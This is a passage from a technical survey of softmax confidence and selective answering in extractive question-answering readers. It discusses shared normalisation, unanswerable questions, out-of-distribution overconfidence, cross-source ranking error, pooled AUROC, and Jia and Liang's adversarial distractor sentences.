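*Simple and Effective Multi-Paragraph Reading Comprehension* describes such a test. Clark and Gardner joined the SQuAD paragraphs from each Wikipedia article into one document, ran a paragraph-level model on a growing number of its paragraphs, and kept the span with the highest summed logits. Performance began to fall once the model received more than two paragraphs. Adding paragraphs made it more likely that the right one was included, but confident wrong answers from the others outweighed this benefit. For a question about how many tree species are in the rainforest, the model assigned higher confidence to "1,160,000", an area in square miles, than to the correct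 "1,100" from another paragraph.

Clark and Gardner suggest two causes: the raw scores include an arbitrary constant, and the model was trained only on paragraphs that contain an answer. In such paragraphs, picking the only number often answers a "how many" question correctly, but this fails when the answer is elsewhere.

Their most successful remedy, *shared normalisation*, processes each paragraph separately but uses one softmax denominator for all the paragraphs *P* sampled from the same document. The probability that the answer starts at word *a* of paragraph *p* becomes

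$$\frac{\exp(s_{ap})}{\sum_{j \in P} \sum_{i} \exp(s_{ij})}$$

where $s_{ij}$ is the start score of word *i* in paragraph *j*. Raising all the scores of one paragraph by a constant now changes the probabilities, so the loss penalises a high level in a paragraph without the answer. With this training, performance no longer fell as the number of paragraphs grew, and it peaked at 72.4% F1 with 15 paragraphs. The cost was small. On the standard task, with the correct paragraph supplied, F1 was 80.2% instead of 80.8%.

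These models predate BERT and used a sum of logits as their confidence. Wang, Ng and colleagues (*Multi-passage BERT*, 2019) found the same problem with softmax probabilities from a BERT reader. When each passage had its own softmax, F1 dropped significantly as the reader received more passages. With one softmax over all passages for a question, F1 rose at first and levelled off after about ten passages.

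Another comparison of the two designs added a separate model that rated the relevance of each passage. On a version of SQuAD in which the system has to find passages in Wikipedia itself, the shared softmax raised F1 from 52.5% to 59.0%. On TriviaQA the gain was much smaller, from 66.9% to 67.5%. The reader with separate softmaxes had also trained on passages without answers, for which the correct output was a marker at the start of the input, so training on such passages did not by itself make the probabilities comparable.

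This evidence doesn't transfer directly to selective answering, because most passages in a search don't contain the answer, whereas every passage in the selective answering experiments does. *Efficient and Robust Question Answering from Minimal Context over Documents* (Min, Zhong and colleagues, 2018) reports that normalising within a passage helped in this easier setting. Its system scores each sentence of a passage by whether it can answer the question, then keeps all sentences above a threshold that is the same for every question.

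Normalising the scores within each paragraph preserves their order in that paragraph, but it made the threshold select sentences more accurately. On SQuAD, selection accuracy rose from 94.7% to 98.3%, with an average of 1.5 sentences kept per question in both cases. On NewsQA, it rose from 84.9% to 91.8%, with 2.9 sentences kept. So when the passage is known to contain the answer, relative scores can be more comparable across questions than raw ones.

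A system that receives one passage per question also can't use shared normalisation. Passages can share a softmax if they compete to answer the same question, but answers to different questions don't compete, and both can be right. Confidence has to be comparable across questions without a shared softmax denominator.

### Questions that the passage does not answer

The probabilities that a softmax assigns to spans always sum to one, even if no span answers the question. Kamath and colleagues tested what this means for unanswerable questions. They used 4,000 questions from SQuAD 2.0, which adds questions written to look answerable from passages that do not contain the answer. The system declared a question unanswerable whenever MaxProb fell below a threshold.

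At its best threshold, the system scored 53.1% exact match, compared with 48.9% for giving every question the same verdict. Perfect detection would have scored around 90%, because about half of the questions in SQuAD 2.0's development set are unanswerable and the reader gets about 81% of ordinary SQuAD questions right. MaxProb was therefore close to useless for detecting unanswerable questions. A trained calibrator did little better, at 54.0%.

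The reader always returns a span, so it gets every unanswerable question wrong. A good ranking would put those answers at the bottom, but MaxProb mostly failed to put them there. These unanswerable questions match ordinary SQuAD questions in topic and style, so MaxProb can fail even on familiar text when the assumption behind the softmax, that one of the spans is right, is false.

One remedy is to add a "no answer" candidate to the softmax. If it always scores 4, passage A's confidence in the earlier example stays at 0.73, because 4 is far below its top scores of 9 and 8, but passage B's falls from 0.91 to 0.26. With the fixed candidate, confidence depends on the level of the other scores as well as the differences between them. In real systems, the model learns this candidate's score from unanswerable examples.

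Learning to recognise unanswerable questions did not improve selective answering under distribution shift. When Kamath and colleagues trained their reader on SQuAD 2.0 instead of the original SQuAD, MaxProb's AURC on the mixture of familiar and unfamiliar questions slightly worsened from 20.54 to 20.81. All the questions in that mixture were meant to be answerable, so being able to recognise unanswerable ones was of little use.

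### Confidence outside the training data

The cross-entropy loss is an average over the training questions. Two networks that give the same probabilities on those questions have the same loss, even if their outputs differ on other questions. Training therefore constrains the probabilities on questions similar to the training set, but on other questions they depend on how the network happens to generalise.

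Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) explored this in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* by shortening SQuAD questions. They used the reader from DrQA, a question-answering system that predates BERT and also multiplies a start probability by an end probability. They left the passage unchanged and repeatedly deleted the question word that seemed to matter least to the reader's confidence in its answer, as long as the reader still selected the same span. They tried several orders of deletion to find the shortest question that still produced that span.

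The shortened questions averaged 2.27 words, compared with about 11 in a full SQuAD question. One passage describes how Nikola Tesla spent money from the investor John Jacob Astor on experiments in Colorado Springs. Given the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?", the model picked the right span with a confidence of 0.78. Given only the word "did", it picked the same span with a confidence of 0.91. Across the dataset, confidence was only slightly lower on the shortened questions than on the originals. On 200 questions that the model had answered correctly, crowdworkers scored 80.6% F1 with the full question and 31.7% with the shortened one.

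It is easy to read too much into these results. The procedure keeps the reader's answer fixed, so the reader is as accurate on the shortened questions as on the originals, and its high confidence on them is not a ranking error. The search is also designed to find extreme cases, such as the question "did", which no user would type.

In another passage, the Panthers used the practice facility at San Jose State and the Broncos practised at Stanford University. Asked where the Broncos practised for the Super Bowl, the reader assigned "Stanford University" a start probability of 0.90 and an end probability of 0.89, or 0.80 for the span. Deleting "Broncos" makes the question fit both places, so a sound measure of preference among spans would divide the probability between them. Instead, the probability of "Stanford University" rose to 0.81. It reached 0.84 when the question was cut to "Where did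 practice Super", and fell to 0.20 when "Where" was also deleted. The reader's confidence evidently came from some match between the passage and a question about a place, not from the word that determines which place is correct.

Feng and colleagues found similar results with versions of the reader saved after every pass through the training data, so overfitting late in training doesn't explain the effect. Further training that rewarded the reader for spreading its probability evenly on shortened questions did help. The shortest questions that kept the same answer then averaged 4.97 words, and people's F1 on them rose to 51.6%. Accuracy on ordinary questions rose slightly, from 77.4% to 78.0%. Training on questions with words deleted at random didn't help. Confidence on unusual inputs can therefore be trained, but the standard loss doesn't train it.

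*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves a stronger result about inputs far from the training data. The theorem covers networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions and computes a linear function plus a constant in each.

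Take almost any input *x* and multiply it by a growing number *α*. Beyond some point, *αx* stays in a single region, where each logit has the form

$$f_k(\alpha x) = \alpha\, v_k \cdot x + a_k$$

The margin between any two logits then grows in proportion to *α*, so the softmax probability of one class approaches 1. If the margin grows by 0.1 per unit of *α*, two-class confidence is about 0.73 at *α* = 10 and above 0.9999 at *α* = 100, ignoring constant terms. Temperature scaling doesn't prevent this, because dividing the logits by *T* only slows the growth. The theorem also requires that no two classes have the same vector $v_k$ within a region, a very weak condition for a trained network.

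*Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that adding a suitable extra class prevents arbitrarily high confidence far from the training data, because the probability there shifts to the extra class. A "no answer" candidate does much the same for spans.

The theorem does not carry over to BERT-style readers. It needs inputs that can grow without limit, and Hein and colleagues point out that it doesn't directly apply even to images, whose pixels have a maximum brightness. Text is further from the theorem's conditions, because a passage is a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary and can't be multiplied by 100. BERT is also not piecewise linear, because it uses a smooth variant of ReLU, attention, and *layer normalisation*, which rescales each vector of activations to a standard size. Layer normalisation produces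 the vector $T_i$ for each word, so in a trained model the length of $T_i$ has an upper limit. The start and end scores are dot products with $T_i$, so they have an upper limit too.

In a related result, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) proved in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* that a trained, infinitely wide network with at least one layer normalisation has a bounded average output on every input, however far from the training data. Similar networks without layer normalisation can produce arbitrarily large outputs. In small curve-fitting experiments, ordinary networks continued the local trend beyond the data, while those with layer normalisation levelled off. The proof assumes a squared-error loss, so it suggests but does not prove that a reader trained with a softmax would behave similarly.

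Bounded scores can still produce very high confidence. With two candidate answers, a score margin of 10 gives the higher-scoring one a probability of 0.99995. Because the theorem doesn't apply to text, there is one less reason to expect extreme confidence on unfamiliar inputs, but that isn't a reason to expect low confidence.

*Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu, 2021) offers a reason, at least for images, why softmax confidence tends to fall on unfamiliar inputs even though nobody trained the network to lower it. A deep network learns to detect features that distinguish its training classes. Unfamiliar images tend to contain fewer of these features, or odd combinations of them, so the last layer's activations are weaker and the logits lie closer together, which lowers the softmax confidence.

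They trained networks on each of five image datasets and used the other four as unfamiliar data. MaxProb separated familiar from unfamiliar images with an average AUROC of 0.877, and a closely related score, the entropy of the softmax probabilities, reached 0.884. Entropy therefore fell 11.6 percentage points short of a perfect AUROC. High confidence in regions of the last layer beyond the training data, the kind of failure in Hein's theorem, accounted for 4.2 of those points. The other 7.4 came from *feature overlap*, where the network maps a familiar image and an unfamiliar one to nearly the same activations, so no score computed from those activations can tell them apart.

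The split depends on how well the density of the training activations was estimated, and the experiments included neither text nor adversarial inputs. They also tested whether confidence separates familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones, which is a different task from separating right answers from wrong ones. Still, if the same holds for question answering models, unfamiliar text that produces familiar activations is a greater danger than text that looks like nothing in the training data.

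### Why MaxProb works well on familiar data

The top softmax probability (MaxProb) is a strong baseline on data like the training data because the expected cross-entropy loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the true frequencies. Suppose that, for questions of a certain kind, annotators mark "gravity" 80% of the time and "under gravity" 20% of the time. A model that gives the two spans probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 has an average loss of 0.50, while one that gives them 0.95 and 0.05 has an average loss of 0.64.

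If training came close to that optimum, MaxProb would be the chance that the top span matches the marked answer. It would then rank answers by their true chance of being right, with no ranking error. Premise 1 would hold even though the loss never compares two questions, because every confidence would estimate the same kind of probability. Differences in passage length would not distort the ranking, since the model would have learned margins that suit each length. Softmax scores spans only relative to others in the same passage, but this causes no problem here because every training and test passage contains an answer.

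Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) tested MaxProb, the top softmax probability, on a range of classifiers in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. The table shows how well MaxProb separated right predictions from wrong ones on in-distribution data, and its average value on the wrong ones.

| Task | Error rate | AUROC | Average MaxProb when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
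| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1.7% | 0.97 | 0.86 |
| Photographs, 10 classes (CIFAR-10) | 5.0% | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| Photographs, 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 20.7% | 0.87 | 0.66 |
| Positive or negative film reviews | 11.9% | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| News topics, 40 classes | 7.6% | 0.91 | 0.62 |
| Parts of speech in newspaper text | 3.7% | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| Parts of speech in tweets | 12.6% | 0.89 | 0.69 |

Wrong predictions often had high confidence, but right ones usually had higher confidence, so confidence ranked them well. Similarly, the digit classifier had an average confidence of 0.91 on random noise, but MaxProb still separated noise from real digits with an AUROC of 0.90.

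These classifiers choose from a fixed list of classes, so every input has the same number of candidates and the effect of passage length cannot arise. Hendrycks and Gimpel did not test question answering. Kamath and colleagues tested extractive readers and found that a trained calibrator had almost no advantage over MaxProb when all the test questions came from SQuAD, the reader's training source.

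MaxProb's success beyond the training data depends on the new data. Hendrycks and Gimpel also used MaxProb from the newspaper part-of-speech tagger to separate newspaper text from other text. The AUROC was 0.80 for tweets but only 0.61 for blog posts, which are closer in style to newspapers. The tagger's average confidence on the blog posts was 0.93.

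## When familiar and unfamiliar questions are mixed

A question-answering service receives some questions that resemble its training data and some that don't, and it usually can't distinguish them. If it applies a single MaxProb threshold, it compares answers to both kinds of question on the same scale. This works only if a given score corresponds to the same accuracy in every source of data (premise 2).

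### Two accuracy curves and one threshold

Write $r_F(t)$ for the accuracy of answers with confidence *t* on familiar data, and $r_U(t)$ for the same quantity on unfamiliar data. Suppose both rise with *t*. Sorting by confidence then orders the answers correctly within each source. If the unfamiliar curve is lower, the same sorting can still go wrong between sources. An unfamiliar answer with confidence *t*′ ranks above a familiar one with a lower confidence *t*, and this is a mistake whenever

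$$r_U(t') < r_F(t)$$

The figures below are invented. They describe 200 questions in four groups of 50, listed from most to least confident.

| Group | Confidence | Right answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, easier | 0.9 | 45 | 90% |
| Unfamiliar, easier | 0.7 | 25 | 50% |
| Familiar, harder | 0.6 | 40 | 80% |
| Unfamiliar, harder | 0.4 | 15 | 30% |

Within each source, the more confident group is also more accurate. But a system that answers the 100 most confident questions answers those in the top two rows and gets 70 right. It would get 85 right if it answered the two familiar groups instead. By Rabanser and Papernot's definition, the ranking error at half coverage is therefore 15 percentage points, all of it from how questions from one source are ranked against questions from the other.

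No single increasing function of confidence can fix this, but a separate function for each source can. For example, the order is right if familiar scores of 0.9 and 0.6 become 0.9 and 0.8, and unfamiliar scores of 0.7 and 0.4 become 0.5 and 0.3. Using a different threshold for each source has the same effect. With the best pair of thresholds, the least confident answers shown from each source are equally accurate. If they weren't, the system could expect to get more answers right by replacing one of the less accurate ones with an answer from the other source. Both methods require knowing which source each question came from.

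Ranking answers correctly doesn't require exact calibration. Lowering the 0.7 to 0.55 would put all four groups in the right order, even though 0.55 still overstates that group's accuracy. Overconfidence on one source hurts the ranking only when it places that source's answers above more accurate ones from another.

### A SQuAD reader on half-unfamiliar test sets

Kamath and colleagues designed their experiment around a mix of familiar and unfamiliar questions. They trained their BERT-base reader for two passes over SQuAD. Each test set combined 4,000 SQuAD questions with 4,000 from one of five other datasets. They used only the HotpotQA questions that the dataset's creators had labelled hard.

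Each run also used examples from a second unfamiliar dataset to train a calibrator, and the results are averages over all 20 pairings of the five datasets. MaxProb on the SQuAD-trained reader does not use the second dataset, so its results are in effect averages over five mixtures.

The reader's exact-match accuracy was 80.95% on SQuAD and averaged 39% on the five other datasets, ranging from 17.98% on SearchQA to 48.43% on TriviaQA. Using MaxProb, it could answer 48.2% of the mixed questions at 80% accuracy and 21.1% at 90%, far fewer than with the best possible ranking.

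Answering every SQuAD question and no others would cover 50% of the mixture at 80.95% accuracy. That is slightly better than MaxProb's result at the 80% setting, and it requires only a label for each question's source, with no confidence score. MaxProb does better at 90% accuracy, because a source label alone can't raise accuracy above 80.95%. MaxProb therefore carries information about individual answers that a source label lacks, but it doesn't make full use of the difference between sources.

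This happens because MaxProb ranks SQuAD answers and other answers equally when they have the same score, even though the SQuAD answers are right more often. The two accuracy curves show that, at a MaxProb of 0.6, about 80% of answers were right if the question came from SQuAD and about 45% if it came from elsewhere. Replacing 100 of these other answers with 100 of these SQuAD answers would leave coverage unchanged and yield about 35 more right answers.

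A calibration check on the mixture could miss this. If equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar answers had a score of 0.6, 62.5% of them would be right, and the score would look well calibrated. *Beyond calibration* (2022) measures *grouping loss*, the error that arises when predictions with the same confidence have different chances of being right. It found substantial grouping loss in vision and language networks even after recalibration.

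Part of the 35-point difference comes from how answers are scored on SQuAD. The training data give one answer per question, but the test data accept several, so the reader is right more often than its probabilities imply. When Kamath and colleagues accepted only one answer per question, MaxProb was well calibrated on SQuAD and still overconfident elsewhere. With that scoring, about 60% of SQuAD answers with a MaxProb of 0.6 would be right. If the figure for unfamiliar questions stayed at 45%, the difference would shrink to 15 points, which is still enough to misorder answers.

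More varied training data made the reader more accurate but barely improved how well its confidence ranked its answers. Kamath and colleagues added 2,000 examples from a second unfamiliar dataset to the reader's training. Coverage at 80% accuracy rose to 51.8%, but the best possible coverage also rose, from 74.9% to 76.8%. The gap between AURC and its best possible value shrank only from 10.9 to 10.8 percentage points.

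When the extra examples came from the same dataset as the unfamiliar half of the test, AURC fell from 20.54 to 16.35. But the reader's average accuracy on that half had also risen, from 39% to 53%. Kamath gives the lowest AURC possible at an overall error rate *R* as

$$R + (1-R)\ln(1-R)$$

which averages about 6.2 percentage points for the retrained readers. The excess was therefore still about 10.1 points. Most of the improvement came from getting more questions right.

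### Which answers end up above the threshold

Kamath and colleagues also report the sources of the answers that MaxProb selected. The "coverage" column in their table gives each source's share of the answers shown, not the share of its questions that the reader answered, and the two sources' figures add up to 100%. The last two columns below are calculated from those figures and the overall coverage and accuracy.

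| Setting | Source | Share of answers shown | Accuracy of answers shown | Share of source's questions answered | Accuracy of answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% accuracy | SQuAD | 62% | 92% | 59% | 64% |
| 80% accuracy | Unfamiliar | 38% | 58% | 37% | 28% |
| 90% accuracy | SQuAD | 68% | 97% | 29% | 74% |
| 90% accuracy | Unfamiliar | 32% | 71% | 14% | 34% |

The 80% setting shows how the calculated columns were derived. The reader answered about 3,860 of the 8,000 questions. About 2,380 of these were from SQuAD, and it got about 2,200 of those right. If it had answered all 4,000 SQuAD questions, it would have got about 3,240 right. The roughly 1,620 SQuAD answers it withheld therefore included about 1,040 correct ones, or 64%.

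SQuAD answers below the confidence threshold were more accurate than above-threshold answers to unfamiliar questions (64% versus 58% at one setting, 74% versus 71% at the other). This couldn't happen if confidence ranked the answers correctly, because every answer above the threshold would then be at least as likely to be right as any answer below it.

The calculation is approximate because it multiplies averages over five different mixtures. The same figures give an accuracy of 79.2% for answers at the 80% setting, which gives some idea of the error. The advantage of 3 to 6 points could be somewhat larger or smaller.

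These averages also understate the possible gain from a better order. The most useful swaps would replace the least confident of the unfamiliar answers shown, which are probably less than 58% accurate, with the most confident of the withheld SQuAD answers, which are probably more than 64% accurate.

Within each source, MaxProb separated better answers from worse ones. At the 80% setting, the answers shown for unfamiliar questions were right about twice as often as those withheld. MaxProb also ranked SQuAD answers higher overall, as it should, but not by enough.

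*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) found that abstaining can widen the accuracy gap between groups of inputs even as average accuracy improves. Here the gap narrowed from 42 points over all questions to 34 at the 80% setting and 26 at the 90% setting. People asking unfamiliar questions would still get fewer answers, and a larger share of those answers would be wrong.

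### Why confidence falls less than accuracy

The reader's MaxProb was generally lower on unfamiliar questions than on SQuAD, yet the reader was still overconfident on them. These findings can both be true if accuracy falls further than confidence does. In the invented example, average confidence falls from 0.75 on familiar questions to 0.55 on unfamiliar ones, while accuracy falls from 85% to 40%, which leaves confidence 15 points too high on the unfamiliar questions.

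Weaker features and longer passages can both lower confidence on unfamiliar text, as described earlier, but nothing in the training loss makes confidence fall by the same amount as accuracy.

A likely reason for the remaining overconfidence is that some cues still raise the score after they have become less reliable. In a SQuAD paragraph, the only place name is often the answer to a question that begins with "Where". A HotpotQA question requires combining facts from two paragraphs, so a place name near the right words can stand out and still be wrong. Kamath and colleagues did not test this explanation.

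In another system, confidence hardly fell. Si and colleagues used a retrieval system whose reader they trained on Natural Questions. The version described earlier applies softmax only to the ten best spans from the top passage. Before recalibration, its accuracy and calibration error on four datasets were as follows.

| Questions | Exact match | ECE | Implied average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
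| Natural Questions (familiar) | 34.1% | 48.2 | 82% |
| TriviaQA | 34.2% | 48.2 | 82% |
| HotpotQA | 22.6% | 59.6 | 82% |
| SQuAD | 12.2% | 62.7 | 75% |

The last column is accuracy plus calibration error, which equals average confidence if the system was overconfident in every bin. On that assumption, accuracy fell by a third from Natural Questions to HotpotQA, while average confidence did not fall. Calibration did not get worse on TriviaQA, where accuracy held up. So unfamiliarity alone did not make this system more overconfident, but lower accuracy did.

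The system differs from Kamath's in ways that could keep confidence steady. The passages always came from Wikipedia, so only the questions were unfamiliar. The retrieved passage might also lack the answer, which a softmax over spans does not reflect. Temperature scaling, a common correction, left a calibration error of 2.7 points on Natural Questions but 13.5 on SQuAD, so the same score still did not correspond to the same accuracy on both datasets.

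The pattern also appears outside extractive question answering. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026) tested a model that assigns probabilities to a given list of options. The model's average top probability exceeded its accuracy on 20 of 22 datasets, and its calibration error tended to be larger where its accuracy was lower (rank correlation −0.83). It was well calibrated on most datasets, with a median expected calibration error of 0.028, but the error reached 0.279 on one dataset of emotion labels.

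### Pooled AUROC can hide the misordering

AUROC for a mixture can look good even when the sources are in the wrong order relative to each other. In the invented example, AUROC is 0.60 within each source and 0.70 for the mixture, but putting the four groups in the right order would raise the mixture's AUROC to 0.78. The mixture therefore has a ranking error that neither source has on its own, even though its AUROC is higher than theirs.

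The explanation lies in which pairs of answers the measure compares:

$$\text{AUROC} = \sum_{g,h} w_g^{+}\, w_h^{-}\, A_{gh}$$

Here $w_g^{+}$ is the share of right answers that come from source *g*, $w_h^{-}$ is the share of wrong answers that come from source *h*, and $A_{gh}$ is the AUROC for right answers from *g* and wrong answers from *h*. Kallus and Zhou (2019) introduced a measure based on the cross-group terms ($g \neq h$) in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification* to examine how risk scores, such as predictions of reoffending, rank people from different groups.

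In the example, 54% of the pairs match a correct familiar answer with a wrong unfamiliar one. The familiar answer has the higher confidence in 80% of those pairs, largely because familiar answers get higher confidence in general. These easy pairs raise the average. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) does not use pooled AUROC as its main result because a score can get a high pooled AUROC by tracking how hard each source is.

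The cross-source pairs can also pull the figure down. Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi (2026), in *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?*, construct a score that ranks answers perfectly within every source but places each source in its own separate band of values. If half the answers in each source are right, and source *g* makes up a share $q_g$ of the mixture, the pooled AUROC is

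$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_g q_g^2$$

With two equally common sources this is 0.75. With ten it is 0.55, close to the value for a random order, even though the ranking within each source is perfect.

The researchers also looked for milder versions in real data, using 35 uncertainty scores for 11,019 answers that the language model Stable LM 2 12B gave on four tasks. In 239 pairs of scores, one score had the higher AUROC on all four tasks in the held-out half of the data. In 66 of those pairs, some mixture of the tasks gave the other score the higher AUROC. The reversals were sensitive to how the answers were graded. Of the 62 reversals the researchers found in the other half, only 13 also appeared in the held-out half under all three grading rules. On photographs with four families of corruption, they found no such reversals in pairs where one score won in every family.

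All 66 reversals disappeared when each score was adjusted to have nearly the same distribution in every task, without changing the order within any task. But this adjustment doesn't improve the ranking of a mixture if the sources differ in accuracy. In the invented example, the familiar answers scored 0.9 would tie with the unfamiliar ones scored 0.7, and the top 100 would still contain only 70 right answers.

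Zhang and colleagues tested extractive readers on pooled datasets, using a MaxProb score that was the sum of logits. On a mixture of SQuAD and HotpotQA, it had an AUROC of 0.58 and covered 38.4% of the questions at 80% accuracy. On a mixture of SQuAD and Natural Questions, the figures were 0.715 and 49.2%. The 0.58 is lower than the roughly 0.69 they would have got by ranking every SQuAD answer above every HotpotQA answer, with no other information, if their reader was about as accurate as Kamath's, which got 45% of HotpotQA questions right. But the level of a logit sum can vary from passage to passage, so the result doesn't show that softmax probabilities do as badly.

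### Changing the proportions

If misordering between sources is the main problem, it should disappear when all questions come from one source. Kamath and colleagues tested this by varying the share of SQuAD questions from none to all, in both the test set and the data used to train their calibrator. The calibrator's advantage over MaxProb, measured by AURC, was largest when the test set was a mixture and close to zero when it contained only SQuAD or only unfamiliar questions.

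This fits the two-curve account. Within one source, a calibrator that rescales MaxProb can't improve an order that is already right, but in a mixture it can use signs of where a question came from, such as passage length. However, the test compares MaxProb with only one calibrator, which used just passage length, answer length and the five highest softmax probabilities. If the calibrator has only a small advantage on a single source, MaxProb may rank that source well, or these seven features may add little information about which answers are right. When all the questions were unfamiliar, the calibrator had also been trained on a different dataset from the one in the test, which may have made it less accurate.

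In a later experiment on questions about photographs, Dancette, Whitehead and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Selective Visual Question Answering by Learning from Your Peers*, mixed ordinary test questions with questions that people had written about the same kind of photographs to make existing models fail. When these made up 10% of the test set, the largest model's accuracy fell only from 77.8% to 74.8%. But the share of questions it could answer with an error rate of at most 5%, using MaxProb to choose which ones, fell from 53.8% to 43.7%. With a 1% limit, the share fell from 16.3% to 1.3%.

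The 1% figures are unstable because a few confident mistakes can change them substantially. On ordinary questions alone, a smaller model's coverage at that level was 3.5% or 14.9%, depending on how much data it was trained on. The drop at the 5% level is better evidence. But the added questions were adversarial, so MaxProb may have ranked them badly among themselves as well as against the ordinary ones, and the experiment does not separate these two effects.

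A threshold chosen on familiar data can do even worse, because it isn't adjusted for the mixture. Dancette and colleagues set a threshold on ordinary questions and scored the same model with a penalty of 100 for each wrong answer, a reward of up to 1 for each right one, and 0 for abstaining. The average score, multiplied by 100, was 6.3 on ordinary questions and −2.5 on the mixture, where abstaining on every question would have scored 0.

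Other evidence on moving thresholds between datasets is harder to interpret. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) reports that thresholds fitted on Natural Questions allowed no answers on TriviaQA. It attributes this to differences between the datasets, but thresholds fitted on TriviaQA's own examples also allowed no answers, so those differences can't be the whole explanation.

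Kamath and colleagues point out that a model can be overconfident on unfamiliar data and still rank its answers within that data well. In the invented example, lowering the unfamiliar scores from 0.7 and 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.3 removes the overconfidence but leaves the answers in the same order. A system that received only unfamiliar questions would need a different threshold but not a different ranking.

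*Auditing System-1 Models on Biosecurity-Relevant Benchmarks* (2026) found that a non-generative model's high-confidence answers had different error rates on different question sets. Among answers with a top probability of at least 0.9, 3.9% were wrong on biology questions, 7.5% on cybersecurity questions and 38.1% on questions about the scientific literature, although only 21 answers in the literature set were that confident. Ranking by confidence still worked within the two larger sets. Withholding the least confident 40% of answers raised accuracy from 85.2% to 97.1% on the biology questions and from 63.4% to 78.9% on the cybersecurity questions.

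## When a misleading sentence is added to the passage

MaxProb can rank answers well only if the cues that raise a span's score also indicate that the span is correct (premise 3). On ordinary SQuAD questions, shared wording is one such cue. A sentence that repeats much of the question often contains the answer, so a reader that scores spans in such sentences highly is usually right. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) deliberately broke this link by adding the distractor sentences described earlier, which share wording with the question but do not answer it.

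### How Jia and Liang wrote the distractors

Their main method, *AddSent*, turns the question itself into a misleading statement in four steps.

1. A program changes the question's meaning. It replaces nouns and adjectives with their opposites, and names and numbers with similar ones. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" becomes a question about an NBC division and foreign distribution.
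2. The program picks a fake answer of the same type as the real one from a fixed list covering 26 types. The fake answer for a person is "Jeff Dean", and in the ABC example it is "Central Park".
3. About 50 grammar rules combine the altered question and the fake answer into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Five crowdworkers each correct the statement, and three others throw out versions that are ungrammatical or that contradict the true answer. This leaves up to five sentences per question. AddSent tries each of them on the reader and keeps the one that produces the worst answer.

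In one SQuAD passage, John Elway leads the Broncos to victory in Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38. The question is "What is the name of the quarterback who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII?" BiDAF, a neural reader that predates BERT, correctly answered "John Elway". After Jia and Liang added "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV" to the end of the passage, BiDAF answered "Jeff Dean".

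If the program finds no word to change, or no sentence passes the fourth step, AddSent leaves the passage unchanged. Scores on the full AddSent set therefore combine results from altered and unaltered passages, and later studies often drop the unaltered ones.

Other versions of the attack use the reader less or more. *AddOneSent* adds one of the approved sentences at random and never consults the reader. *AddAny* adds ten words with no regard for grammar. It starts from random common words, then tries replacing each one with other common words or with words from the question. For each trial it runs the reader and computes the expected F1 of its answer:

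$$\mathbb{E}[\text{F1}] = \sum_y f(y \mid x')\,\text{F1}(y, y^*)$$

Here *x*′ is the altered passage with its question, *f* is the reader's probability for span *y*, and *y*\* is the right answer. AddAny keeps the word that makes this sum smallest, so it is designed to move probability from right spans to wrong ones. High confidence in wrong answers under AddAny would be weak evidence about how confidence behaves when the passage isn't chosen by a search that uses the reader's probabilities. The search also stops as soon as the top answer shares no words with the right one, so some wrong answers may rank first by only a small margin. *AddCommon* works the same way but can't use words from the question.

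The table gives the average F1 of four readers, two versions of BiDAF and two of another design called Match-LSTM.

| Method | What it adds | What it uses from the reader | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | Nothing | 76% |
| AddOneSent | A random approved sentence | Nothing | 43% |
| AddSent | The most damaging of up to five approved sentences | Its answers | 31% |
| AddCommon | Ten common words | Its answer probabilities | 46% |
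| AddAny | Ten common words or question words | Its answer probabilities | 7% |

AddAny's word sequences are less effective against models they weren't built to target. Sequences built against the stronger BiDAF model cut its F1 to 2.7%, but the two Match-LSTM models still scored 49% and 51% on them. When AddSent sentences were chosen against the same BiDAF model, all four models scored between 33% and 38%, so AddSent evidently exploits a weakness they share.

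People had little trouble with the added sentences. Their F1 was 92.6% on the original passages and 89.2% with AddOneSent. It fell to 79.5% with AddSent, but Jia and Liang attribute much of that drop to ordinary mistakes. AddSent counts the worst result over up to five versions of a question, which gives people several chances to make a mistake. Jia and Liang also manually checked 100 questions on which BiDAF failed and found only one added sentence that a reader could take as answering the question.

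### Why readers choose the distractor

AddSent lowered the average F1 of sixteen published readers from 75.4% to 36.4%, and AddOneSent lowered it to 46.6%. For each of the four readers in the table, Jia and Liang examined the questions it had originally answered exactly right. When a reader got one of these questions wrong under AddSent, it picked a span in the added sentence 96.6% of the time. When people answered wrong, they picked a span in the added sentence only 27.3% of the time.

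Min and colleagues tested two readers on AddSent passages, where they scored 52.6% and 57.7% F1. Versions that received only the sentence containing the answer scored 84.2% and 82.5%, close to what such versions score on ordinary SQuAD. So the errors came from competition with the distractor, rather than from the questions simply being hard. When a separate model chose the most relevant sentence, F1 was only 59.7% and 58.5%, probably because that model often chose the distractor too.

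AddAny differs from AddCommon only in that its search may also use words from the question, and this lowered average F1 from 46% to 7%. Results by question length also suggest that overlap with the question matters. Questions of eight words or fewer made up 32.7% of those that the stronger BiDAF system still answered correctly under AddSent, but only 11.8% of those it now got wrong. The odds of a correct answer were therefore about 3.6 times as high for short questions as for longer ones. Jia and Liang's explanation is that AddSent always changes at least one word of the question, which may make the distractor irrelevant when the question is short but leaves most of the other words in place when it is long.
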